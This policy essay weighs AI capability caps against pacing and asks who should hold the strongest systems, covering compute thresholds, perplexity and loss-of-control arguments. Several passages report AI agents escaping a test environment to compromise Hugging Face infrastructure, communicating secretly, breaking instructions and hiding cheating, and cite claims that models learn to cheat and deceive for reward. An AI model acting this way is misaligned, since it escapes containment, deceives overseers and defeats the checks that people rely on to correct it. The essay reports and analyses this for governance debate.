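# Capping AI Capability, and Who Should Hold the Most Capable Systems

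## The two questions and what each side fears

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading artificial intelligence companies published separate appeals for limits on the technology they sell. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of the company, which makes ChatGPT, called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the US Congress for laws to govern how fast the strongest systems improve.

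Altman and Brockman want something close to a capability cap, although they expect it to rise over time, while Amodei wants pacing. A capability cap limits how capable an AI system may be, whether the rule covers building, using or releasing it. Pacing slows capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without fixing a permanent ceiling. Neither appeal is a finished plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit would be set, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

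Whoever checked compliance with the rules would gain a good deal of power, and so would anyone exempt from them. The debate therefore involves two questions that people often confuse: how capable AI systems may become, and who may hold the strongest ones that exist.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so a law needs a more stable definition. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and added revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers.

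Compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises a review in which more than 100 experts attribute recent progress to growth in compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. Compute is the easiest of these for a regulator to work with, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas nobody can be sure how capable a model will be until it exists.

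Training produces a large file of numbers called the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps this file private and can sell access to the model over the internet, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw the service if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot take the file back. Early in 2026 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the choice between open and closed also matters for models near the frontier.

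Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Altman and Brockman describe it as still to come. Amodei prefers the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" for a system at or near that level. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that such a system would probably arrive if the trend linking compute to capability held for only another year or two.

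A capability gap is the difference in strength between the AI systems two parties can use. Gaps can open between companies, between states, or between a state and its own citizens. According to Amodei's figures in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart from each other and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

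### Why the two answers are independent

A person can favour a cap and want many parties to hold the systems allowed under it, or oppose any cap and want a single national programme to hold every important system. The table shows the four combinations.

| | Held narrowly | Held widely |
|---|---|---|
| **No cap** | One company or one state programme builds ever stronger systems and keeps them for itself and a few partners. | Many developers compete without a ceiling and sell, or publish, what they build. |
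| **Cap** | Nobody may build past the ceiling, and only a few licensed holders may run systems close to it. | Nobody may build past the ceiling, and the public may use everything below it. |

Altman and Brockman belong roughly in the bottom right. They ask for limits and, in the same post, for a competitive market in which many companies succeed and no single company wins. The fit is rough because wide holding comes in degrees. If five companies keep the weights of the strongest models and a billion people pay to use them, many people have access but only those companies have control. A customer could lose access overnight, unlike someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

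The table also covers only caps that bind everybody. If a government enforces the cap on companies but exempts its own laboratories, the public is in the bottom row and the government is alone in the top left. No law then limits how far the capability gap between them can grow. Several of the hardest disputes about caps concern this mixed case, which the question "cap or no cap?" leaves out.

The two questions are logically independent, but in practice the answer to one can affect the other. A cap that binds every developer holds the leader at the ceiling while the others catch up. Publishing weights, however, makes a cap harder to tighten. If a regulator lowers the ceiling after a developer has published a model that exceeds the new limit, copies will already be on machines that the regulator cannot find.

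### Four points at which a limit can apply

A limit can apply to training a model, using it inside the company that built it, giving selected parties access, or releasing it to everyone.

A limit on training stops the developer from making the model at all. It is the most drastic option, but it removes the risk that the model will leak or be stolen. But the regulator must judge a model that nobody has built yet, so it has to rely on a forecast or a proxy such as compute. Amodei's November proposals include a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a new frontier model, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

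A developer can put a model to work long before any customer sees it. The model can write the company's software, run experiments, probe computer systems for weaknesses and help design its own successor. Harm can begin at this stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule on public release would not have covered that test. Internal use is also where recursive self-improvement would happen, with AI building more capable AI that then does the same. To slow that loop, Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help train later ones, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails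 and delays Claude update* (2026).

The developer may next open the model to chosen parties, perhaps a government agency or a group of security firms. A rule at this stage decides who gets access and on what terms. Selected access keeps a dangerous system away from most people who would abuse it, while still providing some of its benefits. It also deliberately creates a capability gap between those with access and everyone else, and how fair this is depends a great deal on who chooses the parties.

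General release comes last, either as a paid service that the developer can monitor and switch off or as open weights. Regulators are most used to working at this point, because it resembles the approval of a drug or an aircraft. In June Amodei used the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, as his model, and asked for the government to have the power to block or deter the deployment of AI models that fail testing. By November he wanted that power to cover training and deployment inside the company as well.

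The difference between his June and November requests is larger than it may look, because a rule on release alone leaves the strongest systems with whoever built them. Suppose a law forbids the sale of any model stronger than the best one on the market today but doesn't restrict training. A developer that builds a stronger model next spring can't sell it, but can use it to write code, do research and build the next model. Several rounds later, the public is still using the model from the year the law took effect, while the developer works with something generations ahead. The law would protect the public from misuse by strangers, but it would also widen the gap between the public and the developer. If the developer were a state laboratory, or a company the state could command, that gap would be between citizens and their government.

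### What each side fears

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and that they cannot correct or stop it. Altman and Brockman hold that this danger would remain even if developers perfectly aligned AI's aims with human intentions, because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If the gap between AI and people is itself the danger, good practice will not remove it and some ceiling is necessary. Amodei's view leaves room for careful developers to continue more slowly. The Hugging Face incident lends some support to the fear of losing control, though it was much smaller than the lasting loss that Altman and Brockman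 have in mind. On either view, the limit has to apply early, at training or internal use, because an uncontrollable system can do harm without being publicly released.

People who fear misuse worry about what others will do with capable AI. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), reports that the international expert review lists crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and finds misuse harder to prevent and trace when a model is open-weight. Dean Ball (2026), who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was writing in his own name, argues that no sound balance of power exists in a world where any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people. This fear favours letting only a few hold the most capable systems, but taken alone it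 is no reason to stop anyone from training a stronger model. Someone who feared only misuse could be content with the top left of the table.

Others fear domination by whoever holds the lead. Ball notes that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people: soldiers and police to apply force, officials to run the state, and workers to pay for it. He forecasts that if autonomous machines can do the policing and data centres can produce the revenue, that dependence will weaken, and people could lose their say even while elections continue. In June, Amodei gave more specific examples, including automated drones that would obey an unlawful order human soldiers might refuse, and a surveillance system that could infer the most private details of every citizen's life. He also sees a danger in companies, citing the East India Company, and doubts that either companies or governments can safely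 be the sole holders of such systems. A government is still the greater danger, because it already commands the police and the courts, writes the rules that bind everyone else, and can compel a company on its territory to cooperate.

The opposing fear is that one's own government will fall behind a hostile one. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that countries see a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, for both security and competitiveness. Amodei was blunter in June, when he compared a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. In November he gave the prospect of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason to reject a pause. But he estimates that the American lead over China is only six months to a year, and his comparison doesn't show whether a lead of that size would be decisive. The fear bears on both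 questions, because it counts against a cap that binds one country and not its rivals, and it gives a government a reason to hold systems that its citizens aren't allowed to use.

It is hard to tell how much of the case against a cap rests on this fear. Amodei has two other objections to a pause: the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, a sympathetic but exacting critic, thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would, the obstacle is rivalry between states, which a treaty that both sides could verify might remove. If not, his other two objections would remain even after an agreement with China.

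## Why some say AI capability must be limited

A treaty to remove the rivalry between states would be worth the trouble only if there were a good reason to limit AI. The people who want a limit give different reasons. Altman and Brockman worry about a system that nobody can understand. Ball worries that people will willingly give up control through ordinary business decisions. The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks the danger comes from a particular mix of abilities, and that AI without the full mix could safely become very capable. The reason matters because it affects what a law should limit and whether a government should ever relax that law.

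### Control and understanding

Altman and Brockman's argument runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: A superintelligence would be so far beyond people that they could not follow what it was doing or why.

Premise 2: People cannot control something they cannot follow.

Conclusion: People could not control a superintelligence, even if its developers had given it exactly the aims they intended.

This is a little stronger than what they wrote. In the OpenAI post they claim only that such a system "may" be beyond control.

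The older and more familiar argument is that AI will have the wrong aims. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made it in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 to support an international ban on superintelligence. He points out that engineers grow these systems from data rather than writing them line by line, and cannot see how the result works. Miotti expects a superintelligent agent to pursue objectives of its own, and to be able to overpower any state that tried to stop it. He sees no technical solution coming, because AI is improving much faster than research into controlling it. If that research succeeded and every developer applied it, he would lose his main reason for a ban, but Altman and Brockman would keep theirs.

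Miotti relies on how little developers can see inside their models. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, offers more direct evidence. Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT possible, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50%, though this is a judgement that nobody can check. Breakthrough Journal's sceptical *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face incident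 acted of their own volition, but accepts that they communicated in secret, broke instructions and covered up cheating. Whether they acted of their own volition makes little difference to anyone trying to control such agents.

Altman and Brockman's argument is weak where it moves from "not understood" to "not controlled", because people often control things they do not understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how the drugs remove consciousness, by adjusting the dose and watching the patient. A grandmaster may be unable to explain a chess program's moves, but the user can still close the program. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a financial example in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part, new curbs on trading included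 circuit breakers, which halt the market when prices move too far, whether or not anybody knows why.

Control of this kind requires people to notice when something has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly repeating diagnoses that doctors had made. Nobody caught the error until the tool was in use, when it came to light because patients with sepsis eventually show symptoms. The effects of a superintelligence's bad advice about, say, the design of an economy might take decades to appear.

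Control is also easier when the thing being controlled cannot interfere with the controls. An anaesthetic does not alter the readings on the monitor, but a model that learns to cheat undetected comes close to doing so. This, however, is again the problem of wrong aims. A perfectly aligned system would not hide bad results, and it would not resist being switched off if its aims included leaving people in charge. So when Altman and Brockman assume perfect alignment for the sake of argument, they also assume much of what ordinary methods of control need.

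The argument for a cap still has some force even if people could stop an aligned superintelligence, because they might be unable to judge its advice. Suppose a government asks such a system to redesign the country's pensions, and it returns a plan that no official can evaluate. The officials can refuse the plan but have no grounds for doing so, and after a few good results they will probably approve its plans without understanding them. *„Oamenii sunt vacile viitorului”* ("People are the cows of the future"), from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reports a comparison by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A cow can see people but does not know that money exists, although a sale decides what happens to the cow. Most people do not understand the bond market either, but some human experts do and can warn the rest, whereas there might be no human experts who could judge a superintelligence's plan.

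Perhaps other AI systems could replace those experts. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI to monitor AI and keep well-behaved systems ahead of badly behaved ones. Mowshowitz points out that even this plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

So a lack of understanding alone threatens people's ability to steer an AI more than their ability to stop it. It becomes a reason to fear catastrophe when people also doubt the AI's alignment. That doubt is reasonable, since it would be hard to confirm that a system people don't understand is perfectly aligned.

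### Giving up control through competition

Ball's argument requires no disobedience from any AI. He sets it out in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that he adapted from a lecture at Harvard:

Premise 1: AI will at some point run a company better than people can, including people who use AI to help them.

Premise 2: Human involvement will then only slow a company down, so its owners will have a strong incentive to withdraw.

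Premise 3: The same pressure will act on companies throughout the world economy.

Conclusion: People will hand over control of commerce, and probably much of their political power, without any AI having rebelled.

Ball objects to the end of human primacy, which he believes many people in the industry expect but do not say so openly. He does not predict that everyone will be poor. Machines that held people in high regard might share enormous wealth with them, or a few people might hold nearly all of it, and he objects in either case.

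The evidence for that silent expectation is mostly anecdotal. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who thinks that rule by a benevolent AI is not ideal but better than everybody dying. She reports that such views are common in San Francisco, where she had lived for three weeks. The alignment researcher Jan Leike denies that there is any such consensus. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls turning over governance to AI a terrible idea, but he often welcomes letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole piece of software.

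These denials do not answer Ball's main point, because on his account the outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. Each company automates one more task because doing so is valuable, which is Amodei's own reason for approving of much automation. Amodei does concede that it may make sense to slow or even stop some uses of AI where they disrupt jobs too quickly.

A better objection is that the law can remove the competitive advantage of replacing people with AI. If every bank must have a person decide on loans, no bank gains by removing that person. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulation already works this way where mistakes are dangerous, as with the supervision of medical devices in the United States. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical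 methods that were decades old, and Narayanan and Kapoor see safety as a major reason. A society that wanted people in charge could limit what companies use AI for without limiting its capability.

A required signature does little good if the person signing cannot judge the decision, so this remedy stops working at about the point where Altman and Brockman's worry begins. The rule would also have to bind foreign competitors, including companies in rival states.

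Slow adoption is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the future Ball describes is some way off. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, yet this use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are old, but Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) makes a similar observation about November 2026, when AI was producing new mathematics while the author's bank still had no chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer. This evidence does not test Ball's first premise, which concerns AI that is better than people at running the whole company.

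Ball once told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes interviews, that people might have lost control of technology 50,000 years ago. Even if they did, they probably still have something to lose, because earlier technology needed people to work it, and they could refuse.

Dean Ball's remedy may be the weakest part of his case. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* (2026), a hostile account of the lecture, reports that Ball wants companies to stop building the kinds of system that lead to this outcome, and that he would restrict some knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation, to avoid driving development underground. The Salient objects that this would put a monopoly in charge of everyone else. The objection is fair, because a limit meant to keep people in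 control of their own lives fails by its own standard if it puts a handful of companies or officials in control.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's proposal leaves more room for progress than either of these. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, distinguishes autonomy, meaning independence of action, from generality, meaning breadth of scope, and from intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks. His argument is then:

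Premise 1: AI that matches or exceeds the best humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence together could replace people and escape their control.

Premise 2: AI that lacks this combination can remain a tool, provided that its developers make it as controllable as its strength requires.

Premise 3: Such tools can supply the benefits that people want from AI.

Conclusion: Governments should prevent the full combination and let other kinds of AI become powerful.

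For AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, Aguirre proposes hard caps on the compute used for training and running it, along with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if the developer was not careless. He would allow systems without the full combination to improve. Examples are a chess program that far exceeds any human player but does nothing else, a self-driving car that acts by itself but only on the road, and a very able general model that waits for a person to approve each step. Developers of more limited systems would get protection from strict liability.

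Autonomy is hard to limit because it is easy to add. A developer can take a general model that answers questions, give it access to a browser and a command line, and write a short program that keeps prompting it for the next step. The weights stay the same, but the model is now an agent. In March 2025, Aguirre could still describe autonomy as the property that lagged. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working together to break into another company's systems. An inspector who looks only at a trained model cannot tell whether it will end up as a tool or as something more, because that depends on how people run it. Strict liability helps by making unsupervised use expensive, but competition pushes the other way, because Ball's company saves money by removing the kind of supervisor who keeps Aguirre's system safe.

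A system that lacks part of the combination can still be dangerous. The Breakthrough Journal essay notes that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. In an August 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cite research in which AI models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. A tool that only designed viruses would be neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre argues that people can govern the risks of tools as they govern those of other powerful technologies, which is plausible for most tools but doubtful for this one. Limits based on his distinction would therefore do more to prevent loss of control and the replacement of people than to prevent misuse, which would need separate restrictions in particular fields.

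### Adapting instead of limiting

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that all these arguments share, that AI may soon be something quite unlike earlier technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet. They argue that new methods may appear quickly, but useful products take longer, and reorganising work around them takes decades. They expect people to have time to adjust, and more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI. They regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to build resilience, roughly the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. That September, they restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stressing that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable. They were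 then expanding it into a book for publication in 2027.

People who see AI as a normal technology expect its harms to resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality. They also oppose drastic limits because they think that measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse. For example, a licensing rule that allowed only a few companies to build strong AI would do nothing to address inequality.

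Slow adoption protects people less than it may seem to, though. Ball's argument depends on AI spreading through the economy, so evidence of slow adoption counts against it, at least for now. But the arguments about control can apply to a single laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test inside OpenAI, and the attack did not depend on how many banks or hospitals had adopted AI.

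Resilience works well when the first harm is small enough to learn from. Fist and Khan doubt that this holds for engineered viruses, because protective equipment and other defences might not be ready in time. In computer security, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the US government and eight large companies called for a rapid change in the encryption that much of the internet uses, following recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. This is an example of resilience, but it depends on defenders acting before attackers do, and he warns that AI will gain further abilities that nobody considered in advance.

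In *Society Is Not Software* (2026), Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass argues against a government adviser who wanted to legislate only as problems became apparent. Littlejohn takes from Edmund Burke the idea that breaking a thing is much easier than putting it back together, so the innovator bears the burden of proof. His point applies to resilience too, but it can also count against a cap, because a worldwide system for policing AI research would itself be an innovation, and states might find it hard to dismantle.

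Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe a median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on it. Someone could accept that median and still want protection against a much worse case, as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Whether a limit is good insurance depends on how likely the bad case is and how much harm the limit does if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and neither side has good estimates of these.

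### The reply to Miotti, and the benefits forgone

A critic answered Miotti in more detail in Persuasion in July 2026, arguing that intelligence is a subjective judgement that covers many different competences, so it makes little sense to say that machines are about to exceed humans in it. This is a problem for anyone who has to write a cap into law. It is less of a problem for Miotti, because to be dangerous a system only needs to be better than its opponents at particular things, such as breaking into computers or persuading people.

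The critic also doubts that AI can improve itself without limit, since nearly all real processes level off. They probably do, but they can level off at a very high point. Chess programs, for example, would still beat every human if they stopped improving tomorrow. Fist and Khan list several things that might slow AI research even after AI does most of it, including shortages of compute and data and diminishing returns to effort. They find the present evidence unclear.

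Altman and Brockman report that their own models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The critic argues that AI has become easier to understand, because anyone can now click on a chatbot's "thinking" and read it. But Altman and Brockman can see far more of their models than a user can, and it is not obviously convenient for them to admit that monitoring has become harder.

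The critic's best point is that a ban would also prevent benefits. An AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine, perhaps even a universal one. AI might also help with asteroids, climate change or failing food supplies. John Q (2026) recounts in *The red flag (not that one)* that Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, goes further and believes any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. Amodei also expects AI to save many lives, which is one of his reasons for rejecting a pause.

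Some of the loss from a cap is surely real, because a drug that arrives five years late cannot help the people who died waiting for it. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, so AI's help to attackers and defenders does not cancel out. Aguirre would add that vaccine design does not need an autonomous general system. Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow adoption of AI, and if most businesses have barely begun to use the models they already have, years of benefit remain available under a cap. Less would remain in research, where scientists may be able to use each advance at the frontier almost at once.

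Amodei fears that authoritarian states would carry on through a pause, but at least one of his rivals seems more hopeful about coordination. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026) that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt thinks agreement is possible and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of the world's nations have ratified. The convention shows that states can agree to give up a weapon, but it is less clear that they would give up something as useful as AI.

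Another argument concerns who should weigh the harms and benefits. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), from the newsletter Obsolete, accepts that Amodei wants democratic governance of AI, but argues that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build AI at all. Aguirre claims that overwhelming majorities want slower and more careful development, and do not want smarter-than-human AI that would replace them at work and concentrate power in a few companies. If he is right, a vote might well go against building it, though people who dislike such AI may still be unwilling to accept the drawbacks of a ban.

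### Ceilings and speed limits

Few of these writers ask for a permanent ceiling. Miotti names no condition for ending his prohibition, but Hunt wants a moratorium only until scientists agree that development can proceed safely and the public supports it. Aguirre would permit more independent systems once people had the scientific understanding and institutions to manage them, and only if humanity as a whole decided to go ahead. Ball's argument best supports a permanent ceiling. Better safety techniques would not remove his worry and might make it worse, since owners are more likely to hand their companies over to an AI they can trust.

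Altman and Brockman propose that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the first demonstration should focus on monitorability. People who worry about controlling AI with the wrong aims could accept this scheme if the tests were good enough. But Altman and Brockman also worry about the gap between AI and people, and they allow the ceiling to rise as human capabilities grow. If human capabilities stood still, consistency would require the ceiling to stop rising at some point, however good the safeguards had become.

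Pacing limits how fast AI capability grows. Amodei favours it partly because he thinks AI that builds its successors too autonomously could improve faster than people can control or adjust to it. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. Fist and Khan are more cautious, and recommend that the United States prepare for pacing with measures it would not regret if the risks turned out to be overblown. The best argument for pacing is that defences, research and institutions need time. This should appeal to people who favour resilience, although Narayanan and Kapoor believe AI will spread slowly enough without pacing.

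John Q defends limiting AI capability by pointing to the history of British roads. Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with the nineteenth-century laws that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of motor vehicles. John Q replies that those laws dealt with steam traction engines, which people feared would frighten horses, and that what happened later is more instructive. Britain scrapped its speed limits in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists. The next year the government introduced and enforced a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas, and road deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year.

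This is a good answer to the claim that slowing a technology must cause deaths. It is a weaker guide to AI, because the law restricted how people drove but left manufacturers free to build faster cars. Britain could also correct its mistake after several years of deaths, and people who fear losing control of AI think they won't have that chance.

A speed limit and a rising ceiling might look much the same while safeguards keep pace, with developers moving forward in careful steps. If the safeguards do not arrive, a rising ceiling requires the developer to wait, for decades if necessary, while a speed limit lets it keep building stronger systems and only delays when it reaches the dangerous level.

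## What a cap would measure and how long it would hold

A rising ceiling and a speed limit both need something an official can measure. Nobody can measure how close a model is to superintelligence, so people who want limits have proposed substitutes. A law could set limits on the compute that goes into a model, its perplexity, or its scores on tests of dangerous abilities. It could also make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. Developers could find ways around any of these limits, and most of the limits would weaken over time even if everybody obeyed them.

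### Training compute

To count the compute in a training run, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run, and the share of their capacity that the run uses. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 100 days at 40 per cent of capacity, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). An official can check this total against the developer's chips and electricity bills.

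In 2025 Aguirre proposed limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP a second for running one. The limit on running, which equals about 100,000 of the chips in the example, matters because a model that runs very fast or in very many copies can do a lot of work even if its training took little compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, since otherwise a developer could keep improving a model it already had.

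Anthropic's June 2026 framework uses compute to decide which companies have legal duties, but does not cap compute. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

A fixed compute cap loosens over time because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. Suppose algorithmic progress multiplies what a given amount of compute can achieve by g each year. After n years, a fixed cap allows gⁿ times as much effective compute, meaning the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to divide the cap by gⁿ. The table shows this calculation for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

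| Yearly gain (g) | Effective compute allowed after two years | Cap needed after two years to hold capability still | Time until a fixed cap allows ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.2 times | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 years |
| 3 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 9 | 81 times | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 years |

The best-known estimate of g comes from a 2024 study of about a decade of language models by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That puts g a little under 3, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3.

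Progress may have sped up since then. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises an investigation inside Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. We can't convert this directly into a value of g, because capability also depends on compute and data. But if algorithmic progress alone had doubled in speed, each year would contain two years' worth of it, and g would rise from 3 to 9, the value in the last row of the table.

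In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave more direct evidence that compute is less informative to regulators than they expected (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, in Chinese). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Aguirre's cap would have allowed more than ten times the compute that each of these models used. McCandlish says that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic once supported that threshold as a starting point, but has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

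Even MIRI's limit would allow quite capable models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it finished in 2022. If g was 3 over the next four years, a developer could match GPT-4 in 2026 with 1/81 of that amount, about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, well inside the limit. To address this, MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. That is consistent with the draft's aim, but governments would have to control ideas as well as machines.

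A regulator could instead lower the cap every year, but it would need to know g, and laboratories keep their methods secret. Laboratories also differ in how efficiently they train. Anthropic believes it is more efficient than its competitors, and if so, a single cap would allow it a stronger model. A falling cap would also affect smaller and smaller developers. At g = 6, the cap in the table would fall within two years to slightly less compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

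Some ways of making a model stronger add little to its measured training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less compute. A sensible compute rule would include the compute used to train the large model, but that model might belong to someone else. A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which shifts computation from training to use. Aguirre's limit on the compute used to run models would restrict this only for very large deployments.

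### Perplexity

OpenAI's alternative measures the result of training instead of the effort. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To find the model's perplexity, testers take a text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. They convert each probability into bits, with lower probabilities giving more bits, so 0.5 becomes 1 bit and 0.25 becomes 2 bits.

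Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, which average 1.5. Perplexity is 2 to the power of that average, or about 2.83. This means the model's uncertainty was roughly equal to that of choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token perfectly would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the average, which they call log-perplexity or loss.

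Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity scores of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99. GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

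These small steps on the scale correspond to large changes in ability. Pachocki does not state the base of his logarithm, but researchers normally use natural logarithms for loss. If he did, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and the model that solved the mathematical problems gave it about 47 per cent. The next window would be at about 50 per cent. Nobody could have predicted from these percentages alone that a model would solve the problems at 47 per cent.

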